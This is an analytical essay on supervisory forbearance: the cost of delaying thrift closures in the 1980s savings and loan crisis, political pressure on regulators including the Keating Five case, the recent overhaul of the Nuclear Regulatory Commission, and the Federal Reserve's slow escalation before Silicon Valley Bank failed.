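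The $25 billion estimate may also be too low. It assumes that the liabilities of the 415 thrifts exceeded their tangible assets by 10 percent. That is plausible on book values, since the 118 thrifts that failed between 1980 and 1982 cost the FSLIC about 8 percent of their assets. But book values left out most of the damage that high interest rates had done to old mortgages. Thomson cites an estimate by Kane that the shortfall in the FSLIC's fund had reached $100 billion by 1982, and Richard Pratt, a former chairman of the Bank Board, gave Congress a similar figure in 1990. If they were right, the losses that existed when the Board decided to wait already equaled most of the final loss. Some of those early losses disappeared when rates fell, and losses on property replaced them.

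The Congressional Budget Office made a narrower calculation. It found that failing to close thrifts as soon as they became insolvent accounted for $66 billion of the $127 billion cost of rescuing 1,130 of them, according to American Banker's *Eased Regulations Doubled Cost Of the Thrift Bailout, Study Says*. This figure is more useful than the $135 billion because it compares the same thrifts at two dates. However, it includes only thrifts that the government ended up paying for. Some insolvent thrifts recovered, and closing them promptly would also have cost money.

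### Following 952 thrifts from 1979

DeGennaro and Thomson (1992), in *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, avoided this problem by choosing thrifts based on their capital at the end of 1979, regardless of whether they later failed. At that time, 996 of the 4,038 thrifts that the FSLIC insured did not meet its capital standards. They dropped the 44 that closed or merged during 1980 and followed the other 952 until July 1992.

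They first estimated what it would have cost to deal with all 952 in 1980. They valued each thrift's mortgages as 12 years of payments discounted at the market interest rate, and valued most other assets and debts in a similar way. Only 55 of the 952 were solvent at market values. Including an allowance for legal and administrative costs, prompt closure would have cost $8.36 billion, or $14.71 billion under their most pessimistic assumptions about how long the assets would last.

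By July 1992, only 186 of the thrifts were still independent and in business. The government had directly closed 361, at an estimated cost of $49.7 billion, or $20.34 billion when discounted to mid-1980. Waiting had therefore cost more than twice as much as prompt closure would have, and about $5.6 billion more than the pessimistic estimate for prompt closure.

The result depends heavily on the cost of closing a thrift. DeGennaro and Thomson allowed 0.5 percent of assets for legal and administrative expenses. Kane and Yu thought this unrealistic and cited a study of bank closures that found expenses of 10 percent, though Thomson replied that the correct figure for those banks was 3.5 percent. The 952 thrifts had about $140 billion of assets. At 3.5 percent, closing them promptly would have cost about $12.5 billion, well below the cost of waiting. At 10 percent, it would have cost about $21.6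 billion, eliminating the saving.

But the estimated cost of waiting is probably too low as well. It leaves out 103 thrifts that merged into firms outside the sample. Those firms later failed at a total cost of $12.06 billion in 1980 values, although only part of that is attributable to the thrifts from the sample. The FSLIC also tended to underestimate its losses, by an average of 26 percent between 1984 and 1987. It is therefore fairly safe to say that delay lost money, but not that it more than doubled the bill.

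The comparison also assumes that officials could have closed, merged, recapitalised or taken over almost a quarter of the industry within a year, although the FSLIC had only 34 employees in 1980.

### The cost of waiting after 1985

Kane and Yu asked whether it still made sense to act late in the decade, once the losses were large. The economist Lawrence White had argued that by 1986 the FSLIC could no longer cut the losses by much. Kane and Yu estimated the market value of every insured thrift from reports the thrifts filed from 1985 to 1989. They estimated that 1,073 were insolvent at the end of 1985, with a combined shortfall of $31.8 billion. By the end of 1988 fewer were insolvent, but the shortfall had risen to $50.7 billion, even though the FSLIC had dealt with about $100 billion of thrift assets that year.

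Kane and Yu also argued that the shortfall understates the cost. When a thrift with no capital stays open, its insurer is in effect supplying the capital, and a private investor would want a return for taking that risk. They set that return at 20 percent a year. With the unpaid returns added up from 1986, the FSLIC's position reached $80.3 billion at the end of 1989, including $37 billion in unpaid returns. An investor in such risky firms might well ask for 20 percent, but the $37 billion doesn't count if the cost means only money the government actually paid out.

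Kane and Yu accept that delaying closure by a single year gained about as often as it lost. In 1987, 367 insolvent thrifts recovered, more than became insolvent that year. The FSLIC got little from these recoveries because the owners kept most of the gains. A private insurer in its position would have asked for shares in return for delaying closure.

The same data have supported the opposite conclusion. Benston and Carhill, who thought that many troubled thrifts had not taken excessive risks, argued that forbearance in these years turned out to be profitable for taxpayers. Brumbaugh, Carron and Litan (1989) give figures in *Cleaning Up the Depository Institutions Mess* that make this hard to believe for the last two years. They put the cost of dealing with the 468 thrifts that were insolvent by ordinary accounting at the end of 1986 at $22 billion. By early 1989 they thought the problem would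 cost between $86.5 billion and $136.4 billion. Without weak thrifts that were still solvent on paper, the later range is about $71 billion to $89 billion, some of it for thrifts that had become insolvent since 1986. The earlier figure may also be low. Thrifts that the FSLIC dealt with in 1986 cost it 24.8 percent of their assets, and at that rate the 468 would have cost $31 billion. Even measured from $31 billion, the estimated cost more than doubled in about two years.

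### The savings banks

Mutual savings banks did much the same business as savings and loans, and high interest rates hurt them in the same way. Many had a different insurer, the FDIC, which also let some stay open without enough capital. The FDIC had its own programme of net worth certificates and describes the results as more successful than the Bank Board's. Some savings banks later made poor investments and failed, but the losses were small compared with those of the savings and loans.

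*Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* (Hundtofte, 2017), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares the two insurers' resources when the crisis began. The FDIC had $11 billion to meet expected costs of about $11 billion, and more than 3,500 employees, 460 of whom specialised in liquidating banks. The FSLIC had $6 billion to meet costs of more than $25 billion. The FDIC could therefore close the worst cases and keep the others under close control. The national commission gave part of the credit to the FDIC's limits on growth and its sparing use of accounting devices.

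The comparison is the best evidence from the period that forbearance under this kind of control can work. But the institutions the FDIC supervised also faced different state laws, so the comparison is not a clean experiment. Savings banks in New York and Pennsylvania, for example, had traditionally worked under very restrictive investment rules, according to the FDIC's *The Mutual Savings Bank Crisis*. In New England, where savings banks had broader powers, many sold shares to the public in the later 1980s and took part in a property boom that ended badly.

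### Growth in the states with most forbearance

All these estimates measure only what delay cost the insurer. Forbearance might still have been worth the money if it kept credit flowing and prevented a wave of closures. Hundtofte tested this by comparing growth between states where supervisors left many undercapitalised banks and thrifts open and states where they left few open.

A simple comparison of states with more and less forbearance could mislead, because supervisors might have been more lenient where they expected the local economy to recover. Hundtofte therefore looked for causes of leniency that were unrelated to the economy of the 1980s. One was whether a state offered savings bank charters, which depended largely on how savings banks had spread from Philadelphia in the nineteenth century. States that offered these charters had more thrifts under the FDIC and less forbearance.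 He also used the amount of forbearance in the other states of the same Home Loan Bank district, because some districts closed failed thrifts faster than others.

The more lenient states may have grown slightly faster while forbearance lasted, but the estimates are mixed. House prices rose more there, and firms both created and cut more jobs. After 1989, when Congress replaced the Board and paid for mass closures, annual growth was about 1 percentage point lower for each standard deviation of extra forbearance, a large difference given average growth of 3 percent. House prices and job creation also fell back in these states. Risky property lending had spread beyond the weakest thrifts to other lenders in the same areas.

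This largely undercuts the argument that forbearance at least helped the economy, although not all of the later slump can be blamed on forbearance. The slump came just as supervisors closed hundreds of thrifts at once and the country entered a recession, so the sudden end of forbearance may have caused some of the harm. States with savings bank charters also had the rest of the FDIC's supervision, including its larger staff and tighter control of growth, so Hundtofte may have partly measured the difference between good and bad supervision. His comparison of Home Loan Bank districts is less open to that objection because it holds the regulator constant. It also found slower growth after 1989 where supervisors had been slow to close thrifts.

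## Pressure from legislators and the executive

The Bank Board needed money to close insolvent thrifts, but Congress decided how much the insurer could raise. The Board needed examiners to watch the thrifts it left open, but the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) decided how many it could employ. Politicians can also pressure a supervisor by delaying a bill it needs, choosing or dismissing its head, or telephoning on behalf of one firm.

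Much of this pressure is implicit. Romer and Weingast (1991) argue in *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle* that agencies learn what the relevant congressional committees will tolerate and seldom stray far enough to provoke a hearing or a budget cut. Open intervention is therefore rare even where influence is strong. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because both intervention and its absence would count as evidence for it. Romer and Weingast suggest comparing what an agency proposed with what it ended up doing. The Bank Board suits that comparison because in 1985 it began asking for the means to be stricter and largely failed to get them.

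### Too few examiners and no cash

Thrift assets grew from $686 billion to $978 billion between 1982 and 1984, while the number of thrift examiners and supervisors fell slightly, from 1,379 to 1,337. The Board asked for a much larger budget for 1985, but OMB rejected the request as unjustified. In a comment printed with Romer and Weingast's paper, the economist Robert Litan called the refusal "utterly senseless" because Congress had just allowed thrifts to make riskier investments.

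The Reagan administration wanted a smaller government and encouraged all the banking agencies to cut examination staff, even though, as the FDIC points out, regulated firms, not taxpayers, paid for the examiners. The Bank Board was more exposed to this pressure than the bank regulators because its budget went through both OMB and the congressional appropriations process. OMB's limit had held down the number of examiners. After the Board moved them to the regional Home Loan Banks in 1985, out of OMB's reach, their number rose to 1,990 that year and 2,986 the next.

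The administration was just as reluctant to spend money on closures. Early in the decade, a cabinet council chaired by the Treasury secretary, Donald Regan, oversaw the response to the thrift crisis and opposed using any government cash. The Treasury and OMB urged the Board to use the insurer's promissory notes instead because notes, unlike cash, did not immediately raise the federal deficit. Concern about the deficit therefore gave the administration its own reason to prefer delay. In their February 1986 report, the president's economic advisers explained gambling for resurrection and warned that taxpayers might have to pay, but the administration mostly left the matter to Congress.

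### The fight over the insurer's money

In July 1985 the Board's economists estimated that dealing with thrifts that were already insolvent would cost more than $15 billion. The insurer had $5.5 billion. Edwin Gray, the Board's chairman, told a Senate committee that the estimate was a worst case and very unlikely. In October he told Congress that the insurer needed another $14 billion to $15 billion. Many members did not believe him, because agencies often announce a crisis when they want a bigger budget, the Board's accounting rules made the industry look healthier than it was, and Gray had dismissed a similar figure three months earlier.

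Hardly any organised group wanted Congress to provide the full amount. Insolvent thrifts wanted the Board to leave them alone. Healthy thrifts did not want the insurer to collapse, but they expected to pay for the closures through extra levies, which would have come to more than $1 billion a year for a $15 billion programme, so they preferred about $5 billion. The industry's main lobby, the U.S. League of Savings Institutions, argued for both $5 billion and continued leniency.

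In the autumn of 1986, the House majority leader, Jim Wright of Texas, took a bill off the calendar when it was ready for a vote. Texas bankers and property developers had complained to him that regulators were restricting real estate loans and refusing to renegotiate bad ones. Wright put the bill back only after Gray met him and promised that regulators would cooperate with ailing Texas thrifts. The House then approved up to $15 billion of borrowing, the Senate's version allowed $3 billion, and both bills died when the session ended. Wright's hold delayed the legislation, as did disputes over housing programmes and over whether firms such as Sears should be able to own banks.

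Congress started again in 1987. Wright, now Speaker, met Democrats on the House banking committee, and the New York Times summed up his message as "no forbearance, no bill". The committee voted 25 to 24 to cut the borrowing limit from $15 billion over five years to $5 billion over two. At the end of April Wright decided to support the larger amount, but he still wanted forbearance. The day before, the Board had sued former officers of Vernon Savings, a Texas thrift for which he had sought lenient treatment, and reporters were asking about his connections with failed Texas thrifts. The committee's chairman, Fernand St Germain, then proposed an amendment to restore the $15 billion and keep the forbearance clauses. The House rejected it 258 to 153.

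That July the General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, reported that the insurer was $6 billion in deficit and faced claims of up to $50 billion. The law that President Reagan signed in August let the insurer borrow $10.8 billion, but no more than $3.75 billion in any one year. It also let thrifts in economically depressed areas stay open with capital of 0.5 percent of assets instead of the usual 3 percent. Gray had asked for more money two years earlier, when the problem was much smaller.

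### Who voted against the money

Romer and Weingast used the St Germain vote to test whether healthy thrifts had helped defeat the larger sum. They ran a probit analysis on the 411 members who voted, which estimates how each characteristic changes the probability of a yes vote when the others stay the same. The characteristics were party, general political views, membership of the banking committee, donations from the two largest thrift campaign funds, and the numbers of healthy and insolvent thrifts per district in the member's state.

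Members from states with more healthy thrifts were more likely to vote against the money. For a Democrat of typical views who was not on the committee, the estimated chance of a yes vote was 41 percent with one healthy thrift per district, 31 percent with the average of about five, and 19 percent with ten. For a typical Republican, the figures were 51, 39 and 27 percent. Insolvent thrifts seemed to have the opposite effect, perhaps because they made local depositors nervous, but that estimate was less precise. Campaign money had no significant separate effect.

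The result on healthy thrifts suggests that sound firms, as well as failing ones, can keep a supervisor from getting the money it needs to act. But it rests on only one vote, and a state average is a rough guide to what a member heard from his own district. States with many healthy thrifts may also have differed in other ways that the analysis missed. The result on donations is weaker still, because the measure left out speaking fees, "soft money" given to parties, and gifts from individual thrift owners. The amendment also kept the forbearance clauses, so the vote can show which members opposed the funding but not which ones wanted leniency.

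Romer and Weingast conclude that Congress was the main source of forbearance between 1985 and 1987. The evidence for those years is good, but the Board had favoured forbearance before then without much prompting. Litan objected that thrifts did not always get what they wanted from Congress. In the 1970s both the industry and the Board asked Congress to let thrifts make adjustable-rate mortgages, which would have greatly reduced the later losses. Congress refused because consumer groups objected.

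### Lincoln Savings and the five senators

Charles Keating's property company, American Continental, bought Lincoln Savings and Loan of California in February 1984. Lincoln had been a conservative home lender, but Keating moved it into land, high-risk bonds and speculative loans. According to a chronology in the Los Angeles Times (1991), the Home Loan Bank in San Francisco began examining Lincoln's rapid growth in March 1986. On 9 April 1987, Senators Alan Cranston, Dennis DeConcini, John Glenn, John McCain and Donald Riegle met the San Francisco examiners to discuss the case. Keating and his associates had given $1.3 million to the senators' campaigns and causes, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Keating Aid and Acts by Senators Reported Linked*.

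Lincoln's parent, American Continental, later sued to get the thrift back. Judge Stanley Sporkin found in *Lincoln Savings & Loan Ass'n v. Wall* (1990) that the thrift's officials had looted it. Lincoln paid American Continental $94 million for 1984 to 1987, the tax Lincoln would have owed on its reported profits. Lincoln owed almost nothing under the tax rules, and American Continental had old losses to set against tax, so the parent kept the money.

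Under this arrangement, each dollar of reported profit let the parent take about 40 cents in cash, even if Lincoln had received no cash itself. On 31 March 1987, a Lincoln subsidiary sold 1,000 acres of raw land for $14 million to a company with a net worth of $31,000. The $3.5 million down payment came indirectly from Lincoln, and the buyer never paid the rest. Lincoln booked an $11 million profit and passed $4.4 million to its parent as part of a payment on 9 April, the day the senators met the examiners.

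The senators evidently did not persuade the examiners, who recommended in May that the Board take Lincoln over. But Gray's term ended in June, and his successor, Danny Wall, did not act on the recommendation. Wall, a former senior aide on the Senate banking committee, took the case away from San Francisco and in 1988 had Washington staff begin a new examination. The Board also got American Continental to agree to put $10 million into Lincoln, but Sporkin found that the company raised the money by having Lincoln book another paper profit and send the company about $10 million in "tax". The Board seized Lincoln in April 1989, a day after American Continental filed for bankruptcy.

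The Los Angeles Times put the eventual cost to taxpayers at $2.6 billion, while Time put it at more than $3 billion and wrote that the senators' pleas had gained Lincoln more time. Much of the damage existed by May 1987, and nobody seems to have worked out what a takeover would have cost then, so neither figure measures the cost of the delay. The transfers that Sporkin traced to the following two years came to tens of millions of dollars, and ordinary savers lost more. During the delay American Continental sold its own bonds to Lincoln's customers. A bondholders' lawyer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Draws Fire Over Bond Sales by Lincoln S&L* (1989) estimated these sales at $200 million in 1987 and 1988. An article for the Alicia Patterson Foundation says 22,000 depositors were drawn into the bonds, which deposit insurance did not cover.

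It is uncertain how much of the delay the senators caused. Warren Rudman, vice chairman of the Senate Ethics Committee, said in remarks reported by the Los Angeles Times that it was "simply not accurate" to blame their meeting for a $2 billion loss. The examiners' recommendation a month after the meeting supports him. Sporkin blamed the firm for part of the delay because it had made records hard to obtain and threatened to sue. The stronger case against a senator concerns Cranston's dealings with Wall that autumn. According to a Los Angeles Times reconstruction (1990), a Keating aide brought Cranston's office $250,000 in cheques for voter registration groups. Six days later Cranston telephoned Wall about the friction between Lincoln and the San Francisco regulators, then told Keating about the call.

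The Ethics Committee found that Cranston had engaged in "an impermissible pattern of conduct", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ethics Panel Says Cranston Broke Rules in Keating Ties* (1991). It found that two of the other senators had given an appearance of impropriety and two had shown poor judgment, a result that some critics called a whitewash, as The Christian Science Monitor's *The Keating Five* noted. Few cases come closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because Keating's efforts and their purpose are on record and only their effect on the delay is in doubt. The case also shows the limits of the finding that campaign money did not affect the St Germain vote, since a donor who wants help with one examination has little use for a vote on the House floor.

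### Elections and the timing of closures

Politicians also have reason to care about the timing of bank failures. The thrift crisis hardly came up in the 1988 presidential campaign, partly because both parties shared the blame, according to the FDIC. George H. W. Bush announced a rescue plan 17 days after taking office.

In *The Politics of Bank Failures* (2005), Craig Brown and Serdar Dinç studied large private banks in 21 emerging markets during the 1990s, about a quarter of which failed within seven years. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or withdraw its licence before an election than after one. This pattern held after Brown and Dinç accounted for economic conditions, the state of each bank and lasting differences between countries.

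Wai-Man Liu and Phong Ngo's *Elections, Political Competition and Bank Failure* (2014) found that banks in American states were about 45 percent less likely to fail in the year before an election for governor. These elections follow a fixed calendar, so the study largely avoids the problem that a banking crisis might influence when a government holds an election. The drop came from states where the governor faced little political competition, which makes politics a more likely explanation than chance.

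These studies show a pattern in when banks are closed, but not who was responsible for it. A supervisor might delay a closure on his own initiative to avoid trouble, or a state government might help a weak bank in some other way. A delay of a few months may also cost little, unless the bank is taking large risks in the hope of recovering.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 to reform the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC Office of the Inspector General describes the order's main requirements in *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025). The NRC must reorganise and cut staff, although teams that license new reactors may grow. It must shrink its advisory committee of outside safety experts to the minimum the law allows. It must also work with the Office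 of Management and Budget and the Department of Government Efficiency to rewrite its regulations so that licensing decisions have fixed deadlines. The final rules are due by late November 2026.

The order also directs the NRC to set a fixed cap on the hourly fees it charges for each review, to enforce the deadlines. The NRC has to recover most of its budget from fees. If hard questions push a review past the cap, the agency may have to find the money for the extra hours elsewhere. The cap could therefore limit the resources available for thorough reviews, as the OMB staffing limit did in the 1980s.

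Another order, from February 2025, extended White House review of new rules to independent agencies, including the NRC. In June Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman. The statute lets a president remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Hanson said he had been given no such cause. Executive Order 14300 called for revising reactor oversight to reduce unnecessary burdens, and the NRC announced its cuts to routine inspection hours in March 2026.

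Supporters can reasonably call all this a democratic correction. The public will blame a nuclear regulator for an accident but hardly ever for an unbuilt reactor, so the regulator has reason to be too strict. Voters and their representatives are entitled to strike a different balance. Congress had begun to do so before Trump returned to office. It passed laws in 2019 and 2024 that pushed the NRC toward faster licensing, and in the 2024 law it also asked for a review of inspections. Even the Inspector General accepts that applying rules written for large reactors to small ones can cause delay and expense without a matching gain in safety.

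Critics can point to the combined effect of the changes. An inspector or licensing engineer who has seen colleagues leave and a commissioner lose his job knows without being told which answer his superiors would prefer. Romer and Weingast describe this kind of anticipation, and it could soften decisions that the orders do not cover. It is also not obvious why an administration that wanted only faster licensing of new designs would need to remove a commissioner or reduce the inspection of old plants.

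Both readings are partly right, but the evidence so far is not enough to tell how much. A fall in inspection findings would prove little, because fewer hours of inspection produce fewer findings even at an unchanged plant. Unplanned shutdowns and safety equipment failures would be better measures. Serious accidents are so rare that a regulator could become too lenient and still have a clean record for many years.

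### Separating policy from favours

In 1992, after the Keating hearings, the Senate adopted a rule on helping constituents. According to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Constituent Service*, senators may ask an agency for a status report, urge it to be prompt, express a judgment or ask it to reconsider a decision. They may not decide whom to help on the basis of donations. The committee advises them to stay out of enforcement and investigative proceedings, and to consider whether they would do the same for any constituent "similarly situated".

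The legal ban on private contacts covers only formal proceedings that an agency must decide on a public record. Most supervision is informal. When an examiner is deciding whether to turn a comment into a formal finding, there is no docket and no opposing party, and a call from a legislator or executive official may never become public.

An official who asks for leniency toward a firm should be willing to accept the same treatment for every firm in the same condition, including those without political allies. Because a skilled drafter can write a general rule that fits one company, the official should also make the request in public, where opponents can answer it, and leave the supervisor free to decide the facts of each case. A request made while a firm is under examination deserves particular suspicion.

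OMB's refusal to pay for more examiners was general policy by this test, and so were the forbearance clauses of 1987, although Congress wrote them with a few states in mind. Wright's hold on the 1986 bill fails the test because he used national legislation to extract a private promise about thrifts in his own state. Cranston's call to Wall fails every part of the test.

The test shows whether an intervention is legitimate but not whether it is harmful. Lincoln accounted for about 2 percent of the final cost of the thrift crisis. The shortage of examiners and the insurer's underfunding affected every insolvent thrift in the country and very probably cost far more.

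Executive Order 14300 mostly counts as policy, since its deadlines and staff cuts are public and apply to the whole industry. Hanson's removal is harder to classify. It was not tied to a particular plant, but it gave the remaining commissioners a reason to fear for their jobs in any case the White House cares about. Those cases include the restarts of three closed plants that the NRC was working on at the end of 2025: Palisades, Duane Arnold and the former Three Mile Island Unit 1. A White House deadline for all restart reviews would be policy, but if the White House called to ask the NRC to accept a particular repair at Palisades, it would be asking for a favour, even if the repair turned out to be sound.

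## Slow escalation at Silicon Valley Bank

Unlike the thrift regulators of the 1980s, who needed money from Congress to close insolvent firms, the Federal Reserve officials who supervised Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) could have downgraded the bank or ordered it to change without going to Congress. They had identified many of its weaknesses by the end of 2021. When the bank failed on 10 March 2023, they were still drafting an agreement that would have committed it to fixing them.

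SVB served technology companies and the venture capital firms that invested in them. These customers kept large balances, so 94 percent of the bank's deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022. The bank had put much of the money into long-term government and mortgage bonds. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the day after. The FDIC first expected the failure to cost its insurance fund about $20 billion, and later lowered the estimate to $16.1 billion.

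### The supervisory ladder

Bank supervisors respond to problems in stages. *Bank Supervision* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office, describes the stages the Federal Reserve uses. An examiner usually starts with a matter requiring attention, a written finding that the bank can deal with in the normal course of business. The examiner issues a matter requiring immediate attention for a serious fault that the bank's directors should take up at once. If the bank does not respond properly, the Federal Reserve can take informal enforcement action, such as a memorandum of understanding in which the bank commits to particular corrections. Formal action comes next and includes written agreements, cease-and-desist orders and fines.

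The severity of supervisors' action depends largely on the bank's ratings. Examiners grade a bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and give it an overall grade. An overall 3 generally leads to informal action, and a 4 or 5 to formal action. The bank's parent company gets its own ratings. If a parent with more than $100 billion of assets gets a "deficient-1" on any of three components, the Federal Reserve presumes that informal action will follow. Supervisors who delay a downgrade therefore also delay the usual grounds for enforcement.

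### Satisfactory ratings for a fast-growing bank

The table compares SVB's growth with supervisors' findings and ratings. Most of the figures for assets and ratings come from the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG). The counts of findings come from GAO.

| Year | Assets at year end | New findings | Findings on liquidity or risk management | Overall rating | Liquidity rating |
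|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | almost $70 billion | 14 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2020 | $113 billion | 9 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2021 | $209 billion | 19 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 2022 | $209 billion | 15 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

At the start of 2018, SVB had about $50 billion of assets, the size at which the Federal Reserve then moved a bank into its group for large banks. Examiners and the bank's managers had begun to discuss the move. But Congress loosened the rules for midsize banks that year, and in July the Federal Reserve raised its threshold to $100 billion. The Federal Reserve estimated that this delayed stricter supervision of SVB by at least three years.

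In the meantime SVB stayed with the regional group, whose examiners planned their work with a model designed for banks with less than $10 billion in assets. According to the OIG, the model recommended 50 hours on SVB's liquidity in each of 2019 and 2020, compared with 3,920 and 2,880 hours on credit. Examiners worked more hours in total than the model recommended, but their hours still fell from 7,919 to 6,872 while the bank grew by more than 60 percent. They cancelled five examinations in 2020 because the Federal Reserve had paused on-site work and thought the pandemic posed little direct risk to SVB.

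Even so, these examiners warned in March 2019 that SVB depended on deposits from private equity and venture capital firms, which could withdraw them at short notice, and they issued a finding on how it managed liquidity. They still gave its liquidity the top rating because it had ample funds at the time.

In February 2021 supervisors found serious weaknesses in SVB's information technology and told its managers that they were pursuing an enforcement action. They considered a memorandum of understanding and a lower rating for management. After consulting the Board of Governors in Washington and the California state regulator, which supervised SVB jointly, they dropped both ideas and decided to monitor the bank's progress. In May they again rated it 2 overall and 1 for liquidity.

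### The downgrade that waited

SVB's assets passed $100 billion in December 2020, but a new large-bank team did not take over until the summer of 2021. The San Francisco Fed, the regional Reserve Bank responsible for SVB, had asked for 12 more staff in March. Washington approved half in May and the rest in June, but the team was not complete until August 2022. According to the Federal Reserve's interviews, the team started late partly because senior officials worried about applying the large-bank standards before SVB legally had to meet them.

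The new examiners quickly reached a harsher view. On 2 November 2021 they sent SVB six findings on liquidity, two of them requiring immediate attention. They said, for example, that its stress tests and its plan for raising cash in an emergency were inadequate. All six findings were still open when the bank failed 16 months later.

That autumn the team proposed lowering the bank's liquidity rating and discussed lowering its management rating. The team and Board staff decided to wait six months and gather more evidence. The regional examiners had rated the bank satisfactory only four months before the review began, and the new team felt it needed a stronger case to contradict them.

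SVB's unrealized losses on its bonds grew sharply during those months. At the end of 2021, the bonds were worth about $1.6 billion less than the bank had recorded or paid for them. A year later, after the Federal Reserve had raised its policy rate from 0.25 to 4.5 percent, the gap was $17.7 billion, more than the bank's capital of $15.5 billion. SVB could have sold its long-term bonds at a fairly small loss in late 2021. But the November findings concerned stress tests and planning, and supervisors do not seem to have been close to asking for a sale. A prompt downgrade would have pressed the bank's directors to examine its risks more closely, though they might or might not have focused on the bonds.

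### Seven months on a draft agreement

In January 2022 officials from the San Francisco Fed told SVB's directors that they urgently needed to fix the problems. An examination that spring produced three more findings requiring immediate attention, on the board of directors, risk management and internal audit. On 17 August supervisors finally lowered the overall and management ratings to 3 and rated the parent's governance deficient-1. They lowered the liquidity rating from 1 to 2, which still counted as satisfactory. In their letter, they said they planned a memorandum of understanding.

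In September 2022 the Board of Governors restricted acquisitions by the bank's parent, but the memorandum was still a draft in March 2023. The San Francisco Fed, two parts of the Board's staff and the California regulator all had a say in it, and its drafters also delayed it while they considered whether upcoming examinations would give them more to include. In November examiners proposed lowering the rating for market risk from 2 to 3. They planned to tell the bank in the first quarter of 2023, and the rating was still 2 when the bank failed.

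American Banker reports that Federal Reserve staff said pressure from supervisors led SVB to replace its board chair, chief risk officer and treasurer and to take risk management into account in executive bonuses. GAO judged this inadequate, given what supervisors knew, and thought the San Francisco Fed had "lacked urgency".

### What supervisors missed

SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, not counting consumer compliance. The Federal Reserve listed 12 of them as requiring immediate attention. Thirteen concerned information technology, data or cybersecurity, and six concerned liquidity. Only one, from November 2022, concerned interest rates.

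SVB's interest rate risk was easy to calculate. Daniel Tarullo's *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) puts the average duration of the bank's bonds at 6.2 years. Duration measures how sensitive a bond's price is to interest rates, so a rise of one percentage point would have cut the value of these bonds by about 6.2 percent. SVB held $125 billion of securities at the end of 2021, so a two-point rise would have cost it about $15.5 billion, or all of its capital.

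In June 2022 the Federal Reserve Board's surveillance team named SVB among the banks with the largest unrealised losses and warned that such banks might have to sell securities at a loss if depositors left. But in the August letter, the examiners counted SVB's bonds as a strength because most were Treasuries or had government-backed issuers. The issuers would almost certainly repay the bonds in full at maturity, but that would not help a bank that needed the money sooner.

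On 1 December the San Francisco team reported that customers had withdrawn a net $49 billion during the year, and that the bank might have to sell bonds at a loss if this continued. In February 2023 staff told the Board of Governors that SVB's unrealised losses had reached 110 percent of its capital by the previous autumn.

SVB's supervisors therefore failed in more than one way. Dropping the enforcement action in early 2021 was forbearance, since they had found serious faults and told the bank that action was coming. Deferring the downgrade was closer to patience, because they thought their evidence was incomplete and set a time to return to it, although the OIG believes they already had enough. The examiners also mostly failed to understand the bank's interest rate risk. A stricter enforcement policy would have done little about that, because examiners can only escalate a problem they have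 recognised.

### The Federal Reserve explains itself

Michael Barr, who had become the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision in July 2022, ordered an internal review three days after SVB failed. According to the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023), staff who had not directly supervised the bank completed the review in under seven weeks, with full access to records, internal messages and colleagues. In his cover letter (Federal Reserve, 2023), Barr blamed the bank's managers and directors first, but conceded that supervisors had "failed to take forceful enough action". The review offers several explanations for why they did not act more forcefully, some with much better evidence than others.

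One explanation for the slow escalation is that supervisors wanted too much proof. The Federal Reserve wrote that they felt a need for "ironclad assessments about what had already gone wrong". The deferred downgrade is good evidence for this, because the OIG independently confirmed both the delay and the reason for it. In the internal review, staff attributed this caution partly to policymakers' emphasis on due process. That cause is harder to confirm, because officials in any organisation might hesitate to overrule colleagues who had examined the same bank a few months earlier.

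The review also blames a habit of seeking consensus. Board staff had conflicting roles because they helped decide SVB's ratings and also graded the San Francisco Fed on how well it supervised banks. This could have made San Francisco reluctant to disagree with them. In 2022 they rated its supervision of large banks "Strong" and praised the SVB team. The number of offices involved in the memorandum is on record, but outsiders cannot see who argued for what. Tarullo notes that the official reports contain very little about supervisors' discussions with one another, so it is often impossible to tell whether an examiner pressed for action and a superior refused.

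The most disputed explanation is a change in attitude after 2018, under Barr's predecessor, Randal Quarles. Staff repeatedly told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. The Federal Reserve found no formal policy requiring this, and acknowledged that the effect of the change on SVB was difficult to judge. The Federal Reserve's best example is the abandoned enforcement action of 2021, which staff believed policymakers would not support. The OIG's account of the same decision is compatible with this one, but includes a required review by the Board's lawyers and a debate over whether technology problems justified a downgrade.

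The blogger bankregblog wrote in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* that the review's most interesting conclusions were also "the most nebulous". The law firm Davis Polk (2023) pointed out that the OIG did not blame a cultural change under Quarles, and argued that weakening banks' procedural protections based on Barr's account would be a mistake. Davis Polk represents banks, but its reading of the OIG's report is fair.

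The Federal Reserve was also slow long before 2018. A 2009 report for the New York Fed attributed delay to a culture of consensus. In 2011 the OIG reviewed 35 failed banks and found that many examiners had identified the main risks without acting in time. The SVB memorandum was in draft for seven months, all of them under Barr. Pressure from above probably made an existing weakness worse, but the evidence does not show by how much.

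The change in the rules for banks of SVB's size is much better documented. The OIG agrees that the change reduced the intensity of supervision while the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion of assets. One Board official told the OIG that, once the threshold rose, examiners treated a $95 billion bank like a $10 billion one. It is less certain that stricter supervision from 2018 would have saved the bank. The large-bank team also overlooked the bonds, even though its hours reached 24,719 in 2022, more than three times the 2019 figure.

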